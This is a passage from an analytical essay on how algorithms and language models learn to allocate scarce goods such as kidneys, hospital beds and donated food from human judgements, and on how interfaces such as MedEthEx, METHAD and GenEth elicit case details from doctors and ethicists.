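Some allocation cases are easy. Suppose the bed would raise patient C's chance of survival from 0 to 0.9 and patient D's from 0.9 to 0.95. C is worse off and would benefit far more, so nearly everyone would choose C. Suppose instead that the bed would raise patient E's chance from 0 to 0.01 and patient F's from 0.05 to 0.95. E is slightly worse off, but most people would choose F, because the bed would do E almost no good. A strict believer in maximin would object to choosing F, but a program could still learn from the judgment of a large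 majority.

The trouble starts when the program applies what it has learned. Consider two rules that both fit these verdicts:

- Give the bed to the patient whose chance of survival it would raise the most.
- Give the bed to the patient who would be worse off without it, unless it would help the other patient more than twice as much.

The first rule gives the bed to B, whose chance would rise by 0.45, compared with 0.40 for A. The second gives it to A, because B's gain is only about 1.1 times as large as A's. Both rules fit the agreed cases. A learning program would still choose one, perhaps because it has fewer conditions, and the patient who gets the bed would then depend on which rule is shorter. MedEthEx similarly favors clauses that constrain as few duties as possible.

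More cases with agreed verdicts would narrow the gap, but the most informative ones are the hardest to find. When one patient is both worse off and likely to benefit more, the verdict is easy and the program learns little from it. It would learn much more from cases where one patient is much worse off and another is likely to benefit much more, but people with different theories disagree about those cases.

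The original bed example may be easier than it looks, because doctors can rarely estimate survival accurately enough to tell a gain of 0.45 from a gain of 0.40. Beauchamp and Childress accept chance or queueing when patients are roughly equal in medical utility (how much good the treatment would do). Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel accept lotteries between roughly equal recipients, and Broome would use one if the claims were equal. They could all draw lots for A and B, for different reasons, provided the patients' ages did not change the answer.

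If A's chance with the bed were 0.2 instead of 0.4, this agreement would probably disappear. Giving the bed to A would produce 0.70 expected survivors, compared with 0.95 for B, and no plausible error in the estimates would close that gap. Someone who gives strong priority to the worse off could still choose A, who has no chance without the bed, while someone who cares most about saving lives would choose B. A program could check for such disputes by applying every rule that fits its agreed cases, rather than selecting just one. If the rules lead to different choices, it could show the committee how each option would affect both patients and let the members decide.

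## How have systems learned to share scarce goods from people's judgements?

Kidney exchanges in the United States, Britain and the Netherlands use algorithms to decide who gets a transplant, because there are too many possible matches for people to search. In these exchanges, patients whose willing living donors have unsuitable kidneys can swap donors with each other. Suppose Ann has blood type A and her husband, who is her donor, has type B. Bill and Carol both have type B and donors with type A. Ann can swap with Bill or with Carol, and the other one goes without. Either swap produces two transplants, so an algorithm that only counts transplants scores them equally, and details of the software determine whether Bill or Carol gets the kidney.

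### Breaking ties between kidney patients

Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, used the public's judgements to break such ties. They first asked 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to name four facts about patients that an allocation policy should consider and four that it should not. They kept the three that came up most often: age (80 for, 10 against), health behaviour such as diet and drug use (53 to 5) and general health (44 to 9). They dropped less popular suggestions, including whether the patient has dependants (18 to 5) or a criminal record (9 to 4).

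Another 289 people chose between fictional patients. Each of the three facts had two possible values, which gives eight kinds of patient and 28 pairs. Everyone judged every pair, giving 8,092 judgements. Each judgement is a small justice case with two claimants and an answer.

| Age | Alcohol before diagnosis | Other illness | How often people chose this patient | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 drink a month | None | 94.0% | 1.000 |
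| 30 | 1 drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 76.8% | 0.236 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | None | About 63% | 0.103 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | None | 56.1% | 0.070 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 43.5% | 0.036 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 36.3% | 0.024 |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | None | 23.6% | 0.011 |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 6.4% | 0.003 |

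The scores come from the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of turning pairwise choices into a ranking. It gives each patient $i$ a score $p_i$ so that the probability of a person choosing patient $i$ over patient $j$ is as close as possible to

$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}$$

Suppose Bill is 30 and drank heavily, Carol is 70 and hardly drank, and neither has another illness. The model predicts that about 60% of people, or 0.103 / (0.103 + 0.070), would choose Bill.

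The adapted program first finds the largest possible number of transplants. Among the solutions that reach that number, it picks the one whose patients have the highest total score, so Bill gets the kidney. Freedman and colleagues did not let the scores reduce the number of transplants, because they had not asked anyone to choose between groups of different sizes.

Adding up the scores is still questionable, because they measure how likely people are to choose one patient over another, not how much more important that patient's treatment is. One patient from the top row and one from the bottom row total 1.003, which beats two patients from the second row, at 0.472, but nobody in the survey judged that choice. Freedman and colleagues acknowledged that the scores may not be proportional to importance, so they also tried weights with the same order but tiny equal gaps, from 1 down to 0.993.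 With those weights, the two patients from the second row would win by 1.998 to 1.993. In simulations, however, both sets of weights matched almost the same proportion of each kind of patient, so the order of the profiles mattered much more than the exact numbers.

The simulations covered five years of an exchange and ran 20 times. About 62% of patients found a match whether or not the program used the scores. Every kind of patient had roughly the same chance without the scores, but when the program used them, patients from the top row found a match nearly twice as often as patients from the bottom row. Almost all of this change affected pairs that are hard to match, such as those in which the patient has blood type O, because other patients usually found a kidney either way. Using the public's preferences therefore mostly redistributed kidneys among people who already had the poorest chances.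 Freedman and colleagues take no position on whether this is a reason for or against using those preferences.

They present the study as a proof of concept and advise against using these weights in a real exchange. Setting weights for real use would require patients, donors, surgeons and other stakeholders to take part, and the judges would need to be told how skin cancer in remission affects a patient's prospects.

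### Letting models of people vote on food donations

Researchers could work with the people involved in 412 Food Rescue, a food charity in Pittsburgh. Shops and caterers with surplus food call the charity, and its dispatchers choose a recipient organisation, such as a shelter or a food pantry, and find a volunteer to drive the food there. On a busy day, each dispatcher handled more than 100 donations. Dispatchers often chose whichever organisation came to mind, so 20% of the recipient organisations received 70% of the donations.

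*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a recommendation system built over a year with 23 participants: three of the charity's staff, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting a couple as one) and six donors. Each participant compared 40 to 50 random pairs of organisations. A program used the answers to fit weights to several factors, such as travel time, neighbourhood poverty and the time since the last donation, and scored each organisation by the weighted sum. Participants could also write their own scoring rules. Of the 15 who completed and compared both versions, ten preferred the learned model and five preferred their own rules.

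When a donation arrives, each person's model ranks all the eligible organisations, and the system combines the rankings with the Borda rule. With $m$ organisations, the one in position $k$ of a ranking gets $m - k$ points, and the system adds up each organisation's points across the rankings. Suppose three models rank a shelter first, a pantry second and a school third, while two rank the pantry first, the school second and the shelter third. The pantry then comes first with 7 points, ahead of the shelter with 6 and the school with 2.

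| | Points from the three models | Points from the two models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelter | 3 × 2 | 2 × 0 | 6 |
| Pantry | 3 × 1 | 2 × 2 | 7 |
| School | 3 × 0 | 2 × 1 | 2 |

The pantry wins, although most of the models rank the shelter first. The Borda rule can therefore protect a minority from the option it considers worst. But the result can also depend on an organisation that had no chance of getting the food. If the school were closed that day, the shelter would beat the pantry by three points to two.

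Lee and colleagues chose the Borda rule partly because it is robust to errors, which matters when models are used to predict people's votes. On 50 new comparisons, the learned models' choices matched those of the people they represented between 56% and 94% of the time. Procaccia (2026), one of the system's designers, explains in a lecture that such errors are unlikely to reverse the order of two options whose Borda scores are far enough apart.

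The votes were weighted by role, as all but one of the participants thought they should be. On average, participants gave 46% of the vote to the charity's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Since there were only three members of staff, each had about five times as much influence as someone from a recipient organisation. One participant called the Borda method "very democratic", but that seems too favourable a description of a system that gives the governing organisation nearly half the vote.

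The people who eat the food had no vote. Lee and colleagues explain that these clients usually don't know where the food comes from, so they have little basis for judging the effects on volunteers and donors. The charity also lacked their contact details, for privacy reasons, so staff of the recipient organisations represented them. The researchers planned to include clients later. Their reasons are understandable, but a client could judge the importance of poverty or food access without knowing anything about how food is dispatched.

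Lee and colleagues tested the system on 1,760 donations that dispatchers had already allocated in 2018.

| | Dispatchers | Voting models |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index (0 if every organisation gets the same number, 100 if one gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Median number of donations per organisation | 2 | 4 |
| Share of donations going to the half that received least | About 5% | About 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the recipients' neighbourhoods | 18.3% | 21.6% |
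| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The system did better than the dispatchers on both fairness and distance. Choosing recipients at random gave an even lower Gini index of 32, but random choice does not direct food towards poorer areas. The comparison is probably biased in the system's favour. The simulation excluded organisations that were closed or did not accept that type of food, but a real pantry can also fail to answer the phone or have a full refrigerator. A dispatcher who had to find another recipient at short notice would look less fair in the records than the system, whose recommendations nobody turned down.

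Parts of the project lasted in Suggested Nonprofits, a later tool that grew out of research with Min Kyung Lee and that 412 Food Rescue uses. Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing Data for Fairer Food Distribution* describes it as ranking organisations by set factors rather than by a vote. It removes those that are closed or cannot take the food, and moves up those that are nearby or haven't received a donation for a while. A dispatcher still decides. The lead dispatch coordinator in Pittsburgh praises the tool for spreading donations to newer and underserved organisations, but the account includes no figures on who now receives what.

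Distance and time since the last donation are the two factors the charity's staff weighted most heavily in 2019. The developers also considered food insecurity, but left it out of the tool because the data are patchy. One volunteer in the original study worried that the staff gave too little weight to food access, income and poverty. She still called the collective algorithm fair, but she trusted the organisation less after seeing the staff's models. The research system gave her a share of the vote, but its successor has no obvious place for her view.

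### Matching a program to one medic

Some researchers have imitated a single person instead of combining many people's views. In the Moment, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, concerns decisions on which experts disagree. It began with military triage, where a medic must decide whom to treat first. *Algorithmic Decision-Making in Difficult Scenarios* (Rauch, Addison and colleagues, 2024) describes a case-based system for the programme. The system retrieves similar past decisions and analyses each option in several ways, for example by simulating what might happen next and by applying the rules of thumb that people use under pressure. It then lists factors for and against each option, with weights meant to reflect the values of one trusted decision-maker.

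Suppose a medic has time to treat only one of two casualties. One is more likely to survive with treatment, while the other is the medic's commanding officer. Two experienced medics might choose differently, and systems matched to each of them should then make different recommendations. The design paper does not report how often its system agreed with the people it was meant to imitate.

In related work on language models, *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) presents 62 triage scenarios labelled with six attributes of decision-makers, including fairness and moral desert (how far people's conduct should affect what they get). Kitware (2025), a company that took part in that work, later reported that earlier attempts to align language models had been too coarse and had been affected by the models' own biases. For finer control, it proposed using regression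 to predict degrees of an attribute.

Researchers match systems to individuals largely to gain those individuals' trust. *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems* (2025) reports a link between matching and trust in triage. British researchers have also tested value-aligned triage systems with medics, who learned only afterwards that they had been interacting with AI. The researchers were still analysing the results when UK Defence Journal published *AI tested to support battlefield medical decisions*.

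Trust is weak evidence of justice, because a biased medic may well trust a system that shares the bias. Imitating one person preserves views that would have lost a vote, but the casualties did not choose that person, and their chances would depend on whose values the system had copied.

Rauch, Molineaux and colleagues (2025), in *Role-Based Ethics for Decision-Maker Alignment*, start from professional standards instead. Their framework checks a program's decisions against formal triage guidelines but allows departures that resemble justified past decisions. For example, a medic who has run out of the recommended supplies can do what experienced medics have done in the same situation. This seems a better use of cases than copying a person's values, since a reviewer can examine both the guideline and the precedent. But someone must first establish that the earlier departures were justified,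 or a common mistake could be accepted as an exception.

### Language models choosing between patients

Researchers have also used the kidney judgements to test language models. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) gave a range of models the same 28 pairs of patients and compared the models' rankings with those of the 289 people. All the models agreed with people about the best two and worst two profiles, but they often disagreed about the ones in between. People generally gave more weight to age than to drinking, while many models gave more weight to drinking.

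People were also more flexible than the models. By their Bradley-Terry scores, about 66% would choose a healthy 70-year-old who hardly drank over a 30-year-old who drank heavily and had had cancer. The two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient. Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker, whatever the patients' ages and health. Only two of the Gemini models ranked all eight profiles in the same order as people did.

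When patients differed only in how many family members depended on them, most people favoured the one with more dependants, but Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the one with fewer. On cases designed to divide people, models gave more weight than people did to the years of life a transplant would add and to how much the patient would work afterwards. People gave more weight to how long the patient had waited. People and models nearly always agreed when one patient was better on every factor.

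Most of the language models tested in *TRIAGE*, a 2024 benchmark, did better than chance at mass-casualty dilemmas, but medical professionals had designed these dilemmas to have clear solutions. The kidney results suggest that success on clear cases is weak evidence of success on contested ones.

The models' answers also varied much less than people's. Across 14 comparisons, about 17% of people's answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6.2% of each model's answers over repeated runs. When the researchers added the option of flipping a coin, people used it regularly and models hardly ever did. Offering "I need more information" or "Both patients are too similar" instead of the coin flip made little difference overall.

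Dickerson and colleagues then trained four smaller models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people and tested them on other decisions by the same people. Training raised the best model's agreement with these decisions from 58% to 77%. The model was Qwen-3-14B. A decision tree, which is a simple sequence of questions about the patients, reached 78%. This is useful for a case-based adviser because a doctor can read a small decision tree but not the weights of a language model.

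Neither model could be expected to reach 100% agreement, because the models did not know whose decision they were predicting. Whenever people disagreed about a pair of patients, any single prediction had to be wrong for some of those people. An agreement of 77% may therefore be close to the best possible.

Training also taught the models to flip coins, but usually not in the same cases as people. The person had made a choice in more than 60% of the cases where the models flipped a coin, and the models did not flip one in more than three quarters of the cases where the person had. An adviser like this would appear suitably uncertain overall but give poor guidance about which cases are hard.

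In *Ethical AI on the Waitlist*, Murray, Kim and colleagues (2025) used records of real American patients. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro to choose among 15 medically suitable candidates for each of 20 kidneys. When the prompt omitted blood type, height and weight, GPT-4o and Claude chose disproportionately many women, and Gemini disproportionately many men. When the prompt included those facts, all three models' choices came closer to the proportions of men and women among the candidates.

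The models also ranked all 15 candidates, and fairness was measured with Borda scores, which gave 14 points for first place and none for last. Full rankings reveal bias further down the list, where candidates still have a chance if those above them decline. GPT-4o's rankings varied most from one run to the next.

The study gives stronger evidence that the choices were unstable than that they were discriminatory. All the trials repeat the same 20 allocations, so one candidate whom a model keeps choosing can shift the figures for a whole group. Unequal shares may also be fair if, for example, members of one group have waited longer. A better test would be to change only a candidate's gender or ethnicity and see whether the model's choice changes.

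In a separate task, the models checked whether a donor and a patient were compatible under three rules about height, weight and blood type. Even with the rules in the prompt, they were right only 80% to 88% of the time, although an ordinary program could apply such rules without error. These models and those in the other kidney study date from 2024 and 2025, so a hospital in late 2026 would have to repeat the tests to find out whether newer models have the same biases or make the same mistakes.

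### Which facts about claimants should count?

Freedman and colleagues let the public decide which facts to use, and most participants did not consider race acceptable. Asking the public is a reasonable safeguard, but the instructions mentioned age as an example, which the researchers admit probably made people more likely to name it. More people wanted to count dependants than to exclude them, which met the original condition, but dependants fell below the popularity cut-off. Most people favoured patients with dependants in the later comparisons, so the cut-off removed a fact that can change people's decisions.

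A fact that people accept may also matter to them for different reasons. One person may choose the lighter drinker because they think heavy drinkers are partly responsible for their illness, and another because they expect heavy drinkers to benefit less from a transplant. The weights are the same either way. But if doctors showed that past drinking has no effect on a transplant's success, only the second person would have a reason to ignore past drinking. Recording people's reasons in the case base could make it possible to distinguish these judgements.

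Lee and colleagues excluded addresses and types of organisation because these might suggest the clients' race, age or gender. They kept the neighbourhood's income and poverty rate, which are useful but imprecise. One participant worked at a pantry that served 500 people a month in a neighbourhood with a poverty rate of 5%. Its clients presumably needed the food as much as clients elsewhere, but a model that used neighbourhood poverty would rank the pantry low.

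Facts that look neutral can cause similar trouble for patients. *Computational ethics*, which three of the kidney researchers co-wrote, considers an algorithm that gives priority to patients in better general health. Poorer patients tend to have more illnesses, so the algorithm could disadvantage them even without using income. The paper proposes measuring the effect on poorer patients and then revising the principles and weights. This is probably the best available answer to hidden bias, though someone still has to decide how much disadvantage is unjust.

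### Is the majority's judgement a basis for justice?

There are two reasons to consult many people. First, a group may get closer to the right answer than any of its members would alone. Freedman and colleagues mention this view when they describe voting as a way to estimate an underlying truth. Voting does this best when people are well informed and do not share the same errors. Second, people should have a say in decisions that affect them. Lee and colleagues rely on this reason, and their participants reported more trust in the charity after taking part.

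Who should judge depends on which of the two reasons matters more. To find the right answer, a hospital would want people who understand kidney disease and have thought about fairness, but to make its policy legitimate it would include patients and their families. The Mechanical Turk workers were convenient for a first study, but they had no particular qualification for either purpose. Lee and colleagues chose people better suited to making a policy legitimate, except that they left out those with the greatest need.

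Some members of even a well-chosen group will disagree with the majority. About 40% of people would give the kidney to Carol rather than Bill, but the program gives it to Bill whenever the tie comes down to the two of them. It would do the same whether the majority for Bill was 51% or 99%.

Averaging people's weights may look like a compromise. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) proposed this for self-driving cars, using 18 million choices by 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine website. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, analysed what happens to a minority under that method. In their simplified model there are two groups, and everyone within a group has the same weights. For a minority of 30%, the model gives these results:

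| Cases on which the two groups agree | Disputed cases in which the minority gets its way |
|---|---|
| 83% | 29.6% |
| 50% | 25.8% |
| 17% | 12.5% |

If everybody reports their views honestly, the minority falls further below its 30% share the more the groups disagree. If people exaggerate to pull the average their way, the result may never settle. If it does settle, meaning that neither group can do better by switching to another fixed answer, the majority wins every dispute. Real groups are less uniform than these, but Feffer and colleagues do not expect differences within a group to make the problem disappear.

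Their calculation does not apply directly to the food charity, which combined rankings rather than weights, but they point out that the Borda rule is also open to strategic voting. Lee and colleagues had already responded to this worry, arguing that each model is used in many unpredictable decisions, so its owner can hardly foresee which false answers would help. This is plausible for a volunteer with no favourite charity, but less convincing for a pantry manager, who could overstate the importance of whatever distinguishes that pantry.

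One way to give a minority its full share is to pick a participant at random for each decision and follow that person's view. Nobody gains by lying, and a 40% minority gets its way in about 40% of disputes. Money can be shared less arbitrarily. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) extends a voting method that gives each participant an equal part of a virtual budget to spend on projects they support. A large enough minority can then fund something it wants, even if most people would have spent the money elsewhere.

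Kidneys are harder to share in this way. To be fair to both groups' opinions, an exchange could follow the majority's ranking for 60% of ties and the minority's for the rest, but then two patients like Carol could get different answers only because different rankings were applied. A lottery between Bill and Carol would at least give each of them a chance at the kidney.

Freedman and colleagues write that society still has to decide how to act on such disagreements, and that starting from human judgements at least avoids imposing one contested moral theory. Lee and colleagues would limit voting to views that people can justify by principles everyone accepts. This would stop a majority from voting for racial discrimination, but it would not decide between Bill and Carol. Where opinion is polarised, they think public discussion may be needed as well as a vote.

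An exchange has to choose somebody, but a case-based adviser can report how people's judgements split and leave the choice to a committee. The food charity's research tool similarly showed how each group of stakeholders had ranked a recipient. The worried volunteer hoped this would make the staff reconsider. One staff member said she might use the rankings to break a tie between two similar organisations but would not base her decisions on them alone.

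## How can an interface draw the details of a case from its user?

A case-based ethics system needs information from people at two stages. Ethicists first supply the judged cases, and so determine which facts the program can consider. Later, a doctor who wants advice has to describe a patient, often in a hurry and without knowing which details the program needs. The Andersons and Armen called for a better interface with the doctor in mind. But a doctor can only answer questions that somebody thought to include, so eliciting the right facts from ethicists matters at least as much.

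### How MedEthEx questions the doctor

MedEthEx asks the doctor ordinary questions about the patient and converts the answers into duty values, so the doctor never has to enter them. The Andersons and Armen demonstrate this on a case outside the training set. In it, a patient refuses an antibiotic for religious reasons, as in the training case, but the complications that the drug would prevent are probably not severe.

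The program first asks whether the patient understands the consequences of his refusal. It then asks about outside pressure and inner constraints, either of which would make the refusal less than fully autonomous. It also asks what harm and benefit are at stake. In the test case, the patient understands his situation and the doctor sees no pressure or constraint.

| What the doctor reports | Duty | Accept | Try again | Differential for accepting |
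|---|---|---|---|---|
| The patient understands; no outside pressure; no inner constraint | Respect for autonomy | +2 | −1 | +3 |
| Refusing will probably lead to some harm, but not severe harm | Nonmaleficence | −1 | +1 | −2 |

The +3 for autonomy satisfies the clause the program learned from the first antibiotic case, so the program advises accepting the refusal whatever the doctor answers about benefit.

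Now suppose a nurse mentions that the man's family would shun him for taking medicine, and the doctor reports outside pressure. Accepting the refusal then gets only +1 for autonomy, so trying again is worse on autonomy by only 2. Trying again is also better on nonmaleficence by 2, which satisfies the clause from the cancer case, so this one changed answer reverses the advice.

Three yes-or-no questions about autonomy allow eight sets of answers, and the program treats seven of them alike. A man who misunderstands his illness, is in severe pain and depends on a domineering brother gets the same score as a man with only the last of these problems. The doctor should have quite different second conversations with the two men, so the interface would be more useful if it also showed which answers lowered the score.

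A designer could use MedEthEx's rule to skip questions that wouldn't change the advice. If a patient's refusal is fully autonomous, the other duties make no difference. Otherwise, benefit matters only when there is no harm. Of the 18 possible combinations, nine would need information about one duty, six about two duties and the other three about all three duties, an average of about 1.7 duties per combination.

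With so few questions, it is probably better to ask them all. A doctor may distrust a program that advises accepting a refusal without asking how much harm the refusal would do. Skipping questions would also leave the stored case without facts that a later version of the rule might need. But skipping becomes more attractive as questionnaires get longer.

### METHAD's twenty inputs

A doctor using MedEthEx has to combine how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. In METHAD, by Meier and colleagues, the user enters the size and the probability of a gain or loss separately, which lets them distinguish a small chance of a cure from a near-certain slight improvement.

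| Topic | What the user enters |
|---|---|
| Starting point | The patient's present health and likely course without the treatment |
| Beneficence | Possible gains in life expectancy and quality of life, and their likelihood; the patient's preference between a longer life and a better one |
| Nonmaleficence | Possible losses in life expectancy and quality of life, and their likelihood; the patient's willingness to take the risk |
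| Respect for autonomy | Decision-making capacity; whether the patient is an adult; any advance directive and how well it fits the situation; any surrogate and how well that person knows the patient's wishes |

The program needs the illness's likely course without treatment because an extra month means more to some patients than to others. Users set the preference between length and quality of life on a continuous slider, while most other questions have fixed options. This preference matters for treatments such as dialysis, which prolongs life but lowers its quality.

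In Meier and colleagues' system, the user chooses a suitable quality-of-life questionnaire and enters the score. The team did not build one in because existing questionnaires tend to work best when tailored to a particular illness. They designed the form so that laypeople could follow it, and staff can fill in all of it with the patient. This seems wise, since the patient is the best source for several of the answers.

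Doctors usually judge capacity as present or absent. METHAD adds two levels between these, "marginally" and "moderately" capable, because patients who cannot make a decision by themselves may still have preferences that deserve some weight. Meier and colleagues call this addition experimental. If capacity is impaired, the program also takes into account the advance directive, a document in which the patient recorded their wishes beforehand. If there is none or it does not fit the situation, a surrogate can speak for the patient. If nobody knows what the patient would want, the recommendation should depend only on benefit and harm.

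These steps would make it easy to shorten the form. A user who has entered "fully capable" could skip the questions about directives and surrogates, which matter only when the patient can't decide.

Meier and colleagues chose twenty inputs by looking at what usually matters in the discussions of clinical ethics committees. They explain that users lose much of the advantage of having a computer process the values if they must enter too many complicated ones, but that with too few, the program cannot tell patients apart and its advice becomes too generic to be useful.

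Adding questions also increases the need for training data. METHAD learned from a database of 69 cases, but its twenty inputs would have more than a million possible combinations even if each had only two values. With every new question, the program has to learn the importance of another fact from those same cases. A longer form can therefore describe a patient better and still lead to worse advice, at least until the ethicists add more cases.

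Leaving a question out is risky too. The inputs that Meier and colleagues describe for METHAD don't cover outside pressure. Meier and colleagues define capacity as the ability to communicate a choice, understand the relevant information, appreciate the consequences and reason about the options. The believer whose family would shun him can do all of that, so a user would enter "fully capable", and nothing in METHAD's input would indicate the pressure. MedEthEx has far fewer questions, but they do cover outside pressure.

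An omitted fact can also distort what the program learns about other facts. Suppose that most of the pressured patients in the training cases were teenagers, and that the ethicists discounted their refusals because of the pressure. If the program's data included patients' ages but not the pressure, it would learn to discount teenagers' refusals in general. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. A simple precaution would be a box at the end of the form for anything else that seems important. The program couldn't use the text in its calculation, but it could warn the user that the recommendation ignores what they wrote there, and the ethicists could look through the entries for facts that deserve their own question.

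### How GenEth questions the ethicist

GenEth can expose some omissions while the ethicists are still entering cases. If two cases have identical values but opposite verdicts, a new feature or a finer scale is needed to distinguish them.

Simplified versions of two of Anderson and Anderson's driving cases show this. In one, the driver is speeding to get a passenger to hospital, and the car should leave the driver in control. In the other, the driver is speeding for no good reason, and the car should take over. Suppose the ethicist has so far named only two features, respect for the driver's autonomy and keeping within the speed limit. The numbers below are the differentials for leaving the driver in control rather than taking over.

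| Description | Speeding to hospital (leave in control) | Speeding for no reason (take over) |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy, speed limit | +2, −2 | +2, −2 |
| With a new feature, preventing imminent harm | +2, −2, +2 | +2, −2, 0 |
| With a finer scale for speeding | +2, −2 | +2, −4 |

The first row is a contradiction. The ethicist can resolve it by adding a feature for the danger to the passenger. If the second driver was going much faster than the first, a finer scale for speeding would also work. Either change makes the data consistent, but they have different consequences for a third driver, who is going very fast on the way to hospital. This driver looks the same as the one the car should stop if the ethicist adds only the finer scale, and the same as the one it should leave alone if the ethicist adds only the new feature.

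The program can therefore detect that something is missing, but the ethicist has to work out what it is. A hurried ethicist might choose the finer scale because it takes less thought. Anderson and Anderson's own training cases include both changes, and the principle GenEth learned from them would leave the third driver in control.

GenEth's interface makes it fairly easy to follow how each case affects the principle. It displays the current principle in ordinary language, clause by clause, and updates it after each case. A graph links every case to its features and duties and to the clause that covers it. A help function suggests what kind of case might refine the principle further. This is useful because an ethicist who enters only the cases that come to mind may never enter two that contradict each other.

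The check for contradictions doesn't catch inconsistent scores. In one training case, a driver who is alone in the car brakes for a bale of hay while another vehicle is close behind. The ethicist widened the scale for this case and gave taking control +2 for preventing imminent harm. In another, the car is about to hit a person, and taking control gets only +1. It is hard to see why the danger to the person on the road should count for less. GenEth doesn't flag the difference, because taking control is the right action in both cases. If the interface listed all the cases in order of their score for harm, the ethicist would probably notice the inconsistency.

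### Generating cases for people to judge

GenEth leaves the ethicist to invent the cases. In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) propose dividing this work among experts, a language model and the public. They aim to collect precedents for how a chatbot should respond to difficult requests, and they worked through the early steps for legal advice.

Feng and colleagues began with 33 seed cases, many of them from a Reddit community where people ask legal questions. In August 2023 they held six online workshops with 20 legal experts, in groups of three or four. The experts considered which of five kinds of response would be appropriate for each case: a content warning, a refusal, general advice, a specific answer or a follow-up question. They then explained which facts their choice depended on. The researchers call these facts dimensions.

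In one seed case, the owner of a mobile game company collects and sells user data and asks what the company's legal strategy should be. The experts wanted to know where the company operates, whether children play the games, what kind of data it collects, what its terms of service say, and whether its advertising partners also collect data. Having experts discuss specific cases is a good way to find questions for an interface, because experts who have to choose a response and defend it to colleagues will probably mention facts that they would leave out of a list written without a case in front of them.

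GPT-4 then varied the seed case along one dimension at a time. For the advertising partners, it wrote three versions: the partners collect no data, collect data but keep it to themselves, or collect data and share it with the company. METHAD's team had similarly added copies of cases with one fact changed. With a language model, an ethicist could produce dozens of such variants in an afternoon and look for where the verdict changes.

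The variants need checking, though. The original owner asks only what the strategy should include, but in all three variants the question also mentions privacy law, advertising rules and users' consent. The owner in the variants therefore knows that consent is an issue, which the original owner may not have known. If people judged the variants differently from the original, the advertising partners might not be the reason.

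In the last step, members of the public rate each response from 1 to 5 on how appropriate it is, how likely it is to harm them, and how likely it is to harm others who ask the same question. They can also edit the cases, which might catch the problem with the rewritten question. Feng and colleagues report no results from this stage. Chen and Zhang's content moderation experiment, from the same research group, used existing decisions and ratings, so it doesn't show how well this way of collecting judgements works.

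The ratings also leave out people's reasons. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares AI models with judges and points out that a judge who decides a new case gives reasons, which help others use the decision as a precedent. (Caputo has since begun working with the group.) It would help if an ethics adviser asked at least one more question, about which fact mattered most to the rating. Without that answer, a later user who finds a similar case cannot tell whether the similarity is relevant.

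### Describing a case in ordinary language

Language models also let doctors describe a patient in their own words. Doctors then don't have to fill in a long form, and they can mention facts that no designer anticipated. The difficulty is turning the description into something a program can compare with other cases.

ProEthica's user can correct the language model's work after each of its three passes. In Rauch and Weber's worked example, the user edits two definitions and approves one new category in the first pass, changes three definitions and approves two new categories in the second, and corrects one causal link in the third. The user intervenes nine times in all, for 133 items and 18 relations. Correcting a draft is much less work than transcribing a case by hand, which SIROCCO required.

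But people find it easier to correct what is on the screen than to notice what is missing. If a doctor doesn't mention the patient's family, the model has nothing to extract about outside pressure, even though every item it lists may be correct. A review screen for an ethics adviser should therefore also show the categories for which the model found nothing. An empty line labelled "outside pressure" would prompt the doctor for this detail, as MedEthEx's question does.

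The way a doctor tells the story may also affect the advice. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, gave four models 2,939 personal conflicts from Reddit's AmItheAsshole community, along with rewritten versions that kept the central conflict. Small changes, such as removing a sentence or altering a trivial detail, changed 7.5% of the verdicts, which is within the range that changed when the models were simply asked again (4% to 13%). Retelling the story from another point of view, such as the third person, changed 24.3%.

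The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be more consistent. Still, two doctors could easily describe the same patient in these two ways, one as a personal account of a difficult conversation and the other in the impersonal style of a medical chart. Extracting the facts first and basing the advice only on them might help, if both accounts yield the same facts. A hospital could test this cheaply by having a model rewrite some old cases and comparing the facts the program extracts from each version.

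### Do language models ask for the missing fact?

A good human adviser who heard about the religious patient would ask about his family before giving an opinion. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) come close to testing whether language models do this. They gave short moral scenarios to six models and some members of the public and asked, among other things, what further information might be relevant. About 590 other people then compared pairs of answers.

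Four of the six models did better than people at identifying missing information in 12 scenarios from earlier research, but the advantage was small. The reported scores imply that people would prefer these models' answers to the human ones in about 54% to 55% of comparisons. Kilov and colleagues then prepared 12 new scenarios for a second experiment, with less morally loaded language and the important facts hidden among irrelevant ones. Only Gemini 1.5 Flash still did better than people at identifying missing information, and three models did worse at picking out the facts that mattered. By the same calculation, people would prefer Claude 3.7 Sonnet's choice of facts only about 41% of the time.

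The second experiment deserves more weight because it is closer to what a doctor would type into a text box. The human answers were also better than average, because the researchers had picked the best of several for each scenario. But professional philosophers did no better than other people on any of the questions. Either philosophers have no advantage at this task or members of the public can't recognise it. If the public can't recognise it, the public's verdicts on the models are also less reliable.

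Kilov and colleagues asked the models what was missing, but an adviser has to notice this without being asked. There is some evidence that models often don't. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, the models could answer that they needed more information, as people on Reddit do. The models did not use this answer reliably when they had to choose from the fixed list of verdicts, and the researchers left it out of the balanced sample for their follow-up tests.

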